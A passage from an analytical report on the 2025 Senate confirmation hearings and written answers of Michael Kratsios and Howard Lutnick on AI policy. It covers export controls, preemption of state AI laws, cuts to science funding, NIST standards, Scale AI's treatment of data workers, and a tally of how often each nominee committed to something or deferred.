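The AI Action Plan of July 2025, which Kratsios wrote with David Sacks and Marco Rubio, proposes more than 90 actions. It includes all four parts of his scheme. One of its three pillars is infrastructure, such as power and faster permits for data centres, which his scheme left out. The plan satisfied both Kratsios and Cruz on NIST. It backs research into measuring and evaluating AI, as Kratsios had proposed, and tells NIST to delete references to misinformation, diversity and climate change from its AI risk framework. The deletions restrict the subjects NIST can raise and don't improve its measurements.

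### Selling American AI and keeping it from China

Kratsios told Young that he wanted to work with like-minded countries to make American AI "a default AI of the world". Trump acted on this idea the day the plan appeared, ordering the Commerce Department to promote export packages that combine chips, models, software and security.

Eric Schmitt, a Missouri Republican, described DeepSeek as a wake-up call and asked what the biggest obstacle to American leadership was. Kratsios said the country needed to carry out "a promote and protect strategy" effectively. He said export controls on advanced chips protect nothing if the government fails to enforce them and Chinese buyers still get the chips. On the promotion side, he said research money does little good unless it goes to the hardest and most important problems.

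This was a more practical answer than Lutnick's threat of tariffs, because Kratsios wanted the government to stop the chips from getting through. The Action Plan took the same approach, proposing to check the location of advanced chips and to work with intelligence agencies on enforcement. But BIS reports to Lutnick, so the later chip sales to China and the delay over Megaspeed are weak evidence of what Kratsios wanted.

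His two aims also conflict. Selling more chips to more countries makes American AI the default in more places, but it gives smugglers more places to buy from. He did not say which aim should take priority, and Schmitt did not ask.

John Curtis, a Utah Republican, asked what would happen to national security if China led in emerging technologies. In reply, Kratsios talked about the United States, saying that its armed forces and intelligence agencies needed to use large language models. "It would be a shame," he said, to lead in the technology without getting it to the people who fight. Scale AI, which he had just left, was selling AI services to the military. In July 2025 the Pentagon awarded AI contracts worth up to $200 million each to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI.

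### Overriding state AI laws

Moreno asked whether California should decide what cars people in Ohio can buy. Kratsios said he did not know that policy well, but saw the same problem in technology. He said that because Congress had not passed a federal privacy law, the states had created a "patchwork" that served neither industry nor consumers. He also agreed that businesses invest more when they can rely on the rules for a long time. Neither man mentioned state AI laws.

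Republicans in Congress soon applied the argument to AI. In May 2025 the House passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years. Cruz championed a Senate version that tied the ban to federal broadband money. On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban. Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee, who had chaired part of Kratsios's hearing, led the effort because she feared the ban would weaken protections for children and musicians.

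Under the Action Plan, agencies were instead to consider a state's AI rules when awarding AI funds. Kratsios defended the plan before a subcommittee of the Commerce Committee on 10 September 2025, and this time he spoke about AI directly. He told Cruz that a patchwork of state AI laws hurt innovation and favoured large companies, which can afford the lawyers to deal with it. The same day, Cruz introduced a bill that would let AI companies apply through OSTP for temporary waivers from federal rules. The bill would give Kratsios's office its first formal role in regulation.

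After Republicans failed to add an override of state AI laws to the annual defence bill, Trump signed an executive order on 11 December 2025 that set up a Justice Department team to sue states over those laws. States whose AI laws the administration considered too burdensome could also lose some broadband money. The order directed Sacks and Kratsios to propose a federal law that would override state ones, and the White House published its recommendations in March 2026. A president cannot cancel a state law by himself, so the order depends on courts and Congress.

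Small companies do struggle to follow many different sets of rules, and a model sold in one state is usually sold in all of them. But Kratsios's privacy example counts against the ten-year ban. He had blamed the patchwork of state privacy laws on Congress's failure to pass a law, and the ban would have removed state protections without replacing them with federal ones. The December 2025 order is closer to what he told Moreno, because it at least calls for a national standard.

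### Dismissed scientists and research money

Democrats pressed Kratsios hardest about science agencies. Blunt Rochester asked whether mass firings at NIST and the National Institutes of Health would make the country lose ground to China. Kratsios said it was "natural and common sense" for a new administration to assess its team, and that the dismissals affected all agencies rather than targeting science.

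Peters answered that there had been no assessment. He said the administration had dismissed people on probation, which covers newly promoted employees as well as new ones. He summed up the message to those who had been promoted as "Congratulations, you did a great job. You are now fired." This objection is strong, and Kratsios's own remarks had supported it, because if the dismissals fell on every agency alike, according to time in the job, they could not have been based on performance. Kratsios promised only to speak up for science if he became involved in such decisions.

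NIST dismissed about 70 recent hires in early March, fewer than the 500 that the press had predicted. That month, the National Science Foundation (NSF) rehired about half of the 168 people it had dismissed, after a federal judge found that the mass firings were probably illegal. The journal *Science* counted more than 10,000 staff with doctorates in science and related fields who left 14 agencies during 2025, mostly by retiring or resigning.

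Baldwin asked whether Kratsios would rule out a reported 66 percent cut to the NSF. He deferred to the president and the budget office, and said that spending the money on national priorities mattered more than the total. Amy Klobuchar asked him to commit to the research funding levels that Congress had authorised, and he said he would have to coordinate with the same people. Maria Cantwell asked whether he would speak up loudly for the NSF or let someone take "a meat cleaver" to it. He promised to bring scientific advice to the discussion, and she told him he sounded "more like a politician than a science guy".

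Kratsios could hardly announce a budget that the president had not settled, so Andy Kim, a New Jersey Democrat, asked for his own view. Kratsios said it was good that companies now pay for a much larger share of the country's research than they did after the Second World War. He said governments that try to direct science, as China's does, put too much money into the wrong things. Kim pointed out that the triumphs in Kratsios's opening statement, including the atom, the moon landing and the microchip, had relied heavily on public research money or government orders.

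Kim's argument was stronger, because companies spend most of their research money on developing products, and the government is still the largest funder of basic research, at about 40 percent by Kim's figures. Kratsios himself had told Moreno that the government must pay for early work that companies won't do. Growth in private research is therefore no reason to cut public money for basic science, although it may be a reason to choose projects more carefully.

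In its 2026 budget, the administration asked Congress to cut the NSF by 57 percent, to $3.9 billion, while largely sparing AI and quantum research. The request was close to what Baldwin had warned of and to what Kratsios had said about priorities. In a May 2025 speech, he argued that spending less on the right things was better than spending more on the wrong ones. In January 2026, Congress gave the NSF $8.75 billion, about 3 percent less than the year before. That spring, the administration again proposed cutting the agency's budget by more than half, this time for 2027.

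## The written answers of both nominees

Senators' written questions are longer and more exact than the ones they ask aloud, often with a paragraph of background, and a nominee can take days to reply and have staff help draft the answer. Written answers are therefore good evidence of what a nominee's team was willing to put on record, but weaker evidence of what he himself thought. An evasion is also more significant in writing than under a five-minute limit, because neither nominee was short of time.

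Lutnick's answers are in the Senate Commerce Committee's *Democratic Questions for the Record* (2025) and *Republican Questions for the Record* (2025). Many of them reuse stock passages. Tammy Baldwin and John Hickenlooper, both Democrats, received the same paragraph about innovation at NIST and BIS, including the same garbled phrase. When Cantwell asked whether he would support the department's agency for minority-owned businesses, he referred instead to the weather and oceans agency, saying it would be premature to make recommendations before he had talked to it.

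### Lutnick on export controls

Cantwell asked how Lutnick would get AI export controls right, whether he was reviewing Biden's diffusion rule, and what he thought would happen to it. Lutnick replied that Trump's trade memorandum of 20 January had ordered the department to assess these matters, and that he could not comment before the Senate confirmed him. Two Republicans got nearly the same reply. Budd worried that the rule's quotas on computing power would make American companies lose their lead in friendly countries, and Jerry Moran of Kansas asked what loopholes Lutnick saw in the existing controls.

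This caution is fair, because a review has little point if its head announces the result beforehand. But Lutnick was deferring to a review he would run himself, and he had talked freely at the hearing about how China got around the controls.

Lutnick's written answers do not repeat the claim that DeepSeek stole from American companies or the idea of backing export controls with tariffs, though a question from Moran gave him a chance to raise both. Moran argued that DeepSeek's success with less advanced chips cast doubt on whether chip controls slow China down at all, and asked Lutnick to work with him on a way forward. Lutnick answered "Absolutely" but did not address the argument.

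Hickenlooper asked Lutnick how he would protect American technology without making American companies less competitive. Lutnick called this "a central question" and promised to collect views from Congress, industry and the public. Tim Sheehy, a Montana Republican, complained that chip controls had sometimes hurt American firms and helped foreign ones. Lutnick agreed to review the rules and ended his reply by promising to "unleash American energy".

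He was firmest when Moran and Dan Sullivan, an Alaska Republican, asked about smuggling to Iran. He told both that he wanted strong enforcement to be "a hallmark of my tenure", and he told Sullivan that foreign partners were important for catching offenders. He also agreed to stop Iranian-backed groups from using front companies to evade the law. These promises were about Iran, but BIS also polices chip sales to China, so it is reasonable to judge his later handling of Megaspeed by them.

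### Lutnick on standards and testing

Schatz had told Lutnick that he would submit his question about the AI Safety Institute in writing, but the committee's printed record lists no written questions from Schatz to Lutnick. Young, who co-sponsored the bill on the institute, asked in writing only about chip subsidies and regional technology hubs. Peters sent 13 questions, none about AI.

Cantwell described the institute's work and asked whether Lutnick would support NIST in developing AI standards and tests for "reliability and safety". Lutnick wrote that NIST should ensure American leadership on AI standards, and agreed to work with her, Young and Cruz on legislation. He did not mention testing or safety, though at the hearing he had said that standards and safety might turn out to be the same thing.

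Hickenlooper asked a more specific question. He explained that standards bodies were considering a standard for independent evaluation of AI models, either by a separate unit inside the developer or by a trusted outsider, and asked whether such voluntary standards could help American companies stay ahead. Lutnick had not made clear at the hearing who would test models, and he could easily have done so here because the standards would not be binding. He replied that American leadership on AI standards was vitally important and that he looked forward to working with Hickenlooper.

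Hickenlooper also raised a problem with the cybersecurity rules that Lutnick wanted to copy. He wrote that so many agencies issue or enforce such rules that small businesses struggle to follow them, and that many large companies still fall to preventable attacks. Lutnick repeated that NIST's work was the gold standard and said he would build on it by creating AI standards. He made the same comparison in his answer to Markey, adding that the country should not be "a leader in heavy-handed regulation". Neither answer addresses Hickenlooper's point that good guidance may not make companies much safer.

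Two short replies added more than these longer ones. Klobuchar asked him to review and work on her and Thune's bill on standards for high-risk AI. He said yes, although he had not taken a position on the bill when Thune raised it at the hearing. Roger Wicker, a Mississippi Republican, asked him to align NIST's work with the administration's vision of American dominance in AI, and he agreed to that too.

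His other AI answers were minor:

- He told Moran that the 2027 national tourism strategy would cover emerging technologies such as AI, and said he was aware that AI could help the government get more from its weather data.
- He promised Sullivan to increase American leadership in AI, and promised Schmitt, a Republican, to visit Missouri and help expand its role in the field.
- He told Blunt Rochester, a Democrat, that understanding AI mattered for national and economic security.
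- He told Hickenlooper that data centres and the energy to run them were crucial, and offered to work with him on ways to build more.

### Kratsios on testing, risk and research

Kratsios's answers are in a second pair of files with the same titles, the Senate Commerce Committee's *Democratic Questions for the Record* (2025) and *Republican Questions for the Record* (2025). He was often more specific than Lutnick. When Cantwell asked whether he supported standards and testing for the most advanced models, he said yes "in general", provided they came without excessive regulatory burdens. When Sullivan asked which areas of AI research should be funded, Kratsios named the measurement science behind tests of large language models. This matches what he had told Rosen at the hearing and is his most consistent position on AI.

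He told Hickenlooper that people will not adopt AI systems they do not trust, and promised to seek more technical standards and non-regulatory guidance. He denied that there was "an inherent tradeoff" between innovation and security, and said the administration would keep necessary security standards while removing other barriers. Klobuchar and Schatz both asked how he would build on his earlier work on standards. He sent them almost the same paragraph, but only Klobuchar's copy included the condition that standards help "when not overly burdensome".

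When Thune asked how he would regulate AI, Kratsios promised "a balanced approach" that protected consumers and national interests while leaving room for innovation. He did not say what he would do when protection and innovation conflicted. He also agreed to work with the committee on the "light-touch" law Thune wanted, which he said should secure public trust.

Nobody named the AI Safety Institute at Kratsios's hearing, but Sheehy, a Republican, asked him the most direct written question about it. He asked whether Congress should make the institute an independent judge of American and foreign models, checking them for security threats, political bias and censorship, and also have it promote exports. Kratsios, who would not control the institute, said he would work with the Commerce Department to assess it and find the best path forward for it.

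Kratsios gave Peters a fuller account of the "high-impact" AI uses he wanted agencies to highlight. He said agencies could consider how many people or resources a problem affects, how large the benefit would be, and whether the project is feasible and fits national priorities. These criteria all concern a system's usefulness and leave out the harm it could do. Yet he told Sullivan that he favoured a "risk-based" approach tailored to each use and sector, and he endorsed risk-based regulation to Moran. Peters asked about lists of government systems and the two Republicans asked about rules for companies, but a faulty benefits system can hurt people just as a faulty commercial product can.

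Moran also asked about copyright. He wanted Kratsios to promote American law abroad, including fair use, which permits some copying without the owner's consent. AI companies rely on fair use to defend training their models on books and articles. Kratsios promised to defend American law internationally but did not say whether such training counts as fair use. He also said he would work with allies to keep countries' AI rules from diverging and would oppose governments that demand technology in return for market access.

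Sullivan feared that Chinese language models could spread through foreign governments' tax and health services as Huawei's equipment had spread through telephone networks. Kratsios repeated his plan to "promote and protect" American technology and offered to work with development agencies on exports. When Moran asked about Chinese influence on university research in AI and other fields, Kratsios proposed that agencies and universities share good practice.

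Kratsios's answers about research money depended on how senators put the question. When Democrats asked him to resist cuts to the National Science Foundation, he referred them to the budget process, both aloud and in writing. When Sullivan asked how he would support the basic science behind AI, without mentioning cuts, Kratsios replied that he would "champion support for fundamental science" at the foundation and the Department of Energy. That is his clearest written promise on research, and the administration's later budget requests conflicted with it.

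Klobuchar asked Kratsios to oppose the dismissal of AI experts at NIST, and he answered that OSTP has no hiring power over other agencies. That is true, but he could oppose the dismissals without that power. Schatz wanted NIST to hire or rehire such experts, and Kratsios told him he would assess whether the agency had the people it needed.

Kratsios used the same wording with Schatz and Hickenlooper about exploring ways to help workers adapt to AI. He agreed to work with Cantwell on AI training, and told Blunt Rochester that OSTP should coordinate preparation for AI jobs and that he would help workers gain the skills for them. He told Luján, a Democrat, that "sandboxes", which let companies try out new technology under relaxed rules, can help young industries. Sheehy asked how Congress could support computing infrastructure and open up scientific data for AI research. Kratsios promised to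 work with agencies on infrastructure and favoured sharing data securely in standard formats.

### Scale AI's data workers

Cantwell's first four questions to Kratsios concerned his former employer, Scale AI. The company pays contractors, whom she called "taskers", to review and label training data. She cited an August 2023 *Washington Post* report that it had delayed or cancelled payments to workers in the Philippines and often paid less than the minimum wage. She also cited American lawsuits, one of which alleged that workers had to look at images of murders, fatal accidents and assaults on children without proper safeguards. Several former workers had complained to her office about wage theft.

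She asked what Kratsios had done, as a managing director, to secure fair pay and to protect workers from traumatic material. He said twice that he had not worked on the part of the business that dealt with taskers, "which Scale calls contributors". She then asked how sending such work to countries with weak labour protection was consistent with American leadership in AI. He repeated his earlier answer and added that he would encourage responsible supply chains. When she asked him to make fair standards for AI workers a priority, he said he was committed to policies that protect workers, but did not name any.

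If Kratsios described his job accurately, he was not responsible for setting these workers' pay. But he did not say what he knew about their treatment, or whether he thought the allegations were true. When Markey separately asked how he would improve data workers' wages and conditions, Kratsios replied that labour policy involves several agencies.

### Markey's questions to both men

Markey sent both nominees the same six questions, so their answers can be compared directly. He asked for their plans for AI standards, whether they would have NIST bring experts together to measure AI's environmental effects, and whether they would support voluntary reporting of those effects. He also asked whether biased AI was a problem, what they would do about it, and whether they would keep NIST's face recognition tests independent.

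Lutnick answered the first by pointing to cybersecurity. He promised to include "relevant and necessary stakeholders" in the environmental work, study the reporting idea and review the face recognition programme. On bias, he said only that AI should meet "the highest standards". He had been more supportive at the hearing, where he told Markey that preventing discriminatory algorithms made sense.

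Kratsios answered all six by referring to the AI Action Plan that Trump had ordered. He cited the plan in 12 of his 18 AI answers to Markey, including those on whether companies must test their algorithms for discrimination and on OSTP's own 2022 "Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights". He would be one of the plan's authors, so he could have said what he wanted in it. When Markey asked about reports that officials were using AI to choose which contracts to cancel and which employees to dismiss, Kratsios said he was not familiar with them. He gave only general assurances in response to other questions, on worker surveillance and safeguards for government AI.

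When Blunt Rochester asked whether AI systems are biased, Kratsios wrote that they can produce "inconsistent results" because of poor design or unrepresentative training data, and that engineers should design them for their intended use. Inconsistency is not the same as bias, since a program can consistently make more mistakes with one group of people. But unrepresentative data is a common cause of bias, so he conceded much of her point without using the word. He did not say whether OSTP would work on the problem.

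Markey also asked Lutnick whether he would follow his own department's experts, who had found benefits in openly available AI models and recommended that the government monitor and test AI for harms. Lutnick promised to work with them while reducing "risks that would hinder AI's potential". This phrase refers to risks to AI's progress, but Markey had asked about harm to people. Lutnick had complained at the hearing that Meta's open models helped DeepSeek, but in writing he took no position on open models.

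### How many answers were commitments

The table sorts 78 written answers on AI and chip export controls. An answer counts as a commitment if the nominee agreed to a request or named something he would do, and as a view if he took a position on what the senator asked. Everything else is a deferral, including general statements that avoid the question. The count omits passing mentions of AI, general questions about export enforcement, and Cantwell's two questions about Kratsios's past conduct at Scale AI. A few answers could reasonably go in another column.

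| Answers | Commitments | Views | Deferrals | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lutnick to Democrats | 3 | 2 | 12 | 17 |
| Lutnick to Republicans | 6 | 1 | 2 | 9 |
| **Lutnick, all** | **9** | **3** | **14** | **26** |
| Kratsios to Democrats | 4 | 8 | 24 | 36 |
| Kratsios to Republicans | 3 | 8 | 5 | 16 |
| **Kratsios, all** | **7** | **16** | **29** | **52** |

Lutnick's "Yes" to Klobuchar is a commitment because she asked him to review her bill and work on it, but it is a weak one because he could do both and still oppose the bill. Kratsios's statement to Cantwell that he supported testing advanced models is a view, because he promised no action. Lutnick's reply to Budd on the diffusion rule is a deferral, because Budd asked whether the rule worried him and Lutnick said only that the department would study it.

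Markey's questions account for much of the difference between the parties. Without them, Kratsios deferred on about a third of his answers to each party, 6 of 18 to Democrats and 5 of 16 to Republicans. Lutnick still deferred much more often with Democrats (6 of 10 answers) than with Republicans (2 of 9), but some Republicans had asked him for things that were easy to agree to, such as a visit to Missouri.

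Democrats asked mostly about standards, discrimination, workers and the environment. Republicans were more concerned with China, foreign regulation and the burden on American companies. Members of both parties asked about the diffusion rule, model testing and bias. On bias, Markey and Blunt Rochester were concerned about discrimination, while Sheehy wanted the AI Safety Institute to look for political bias.
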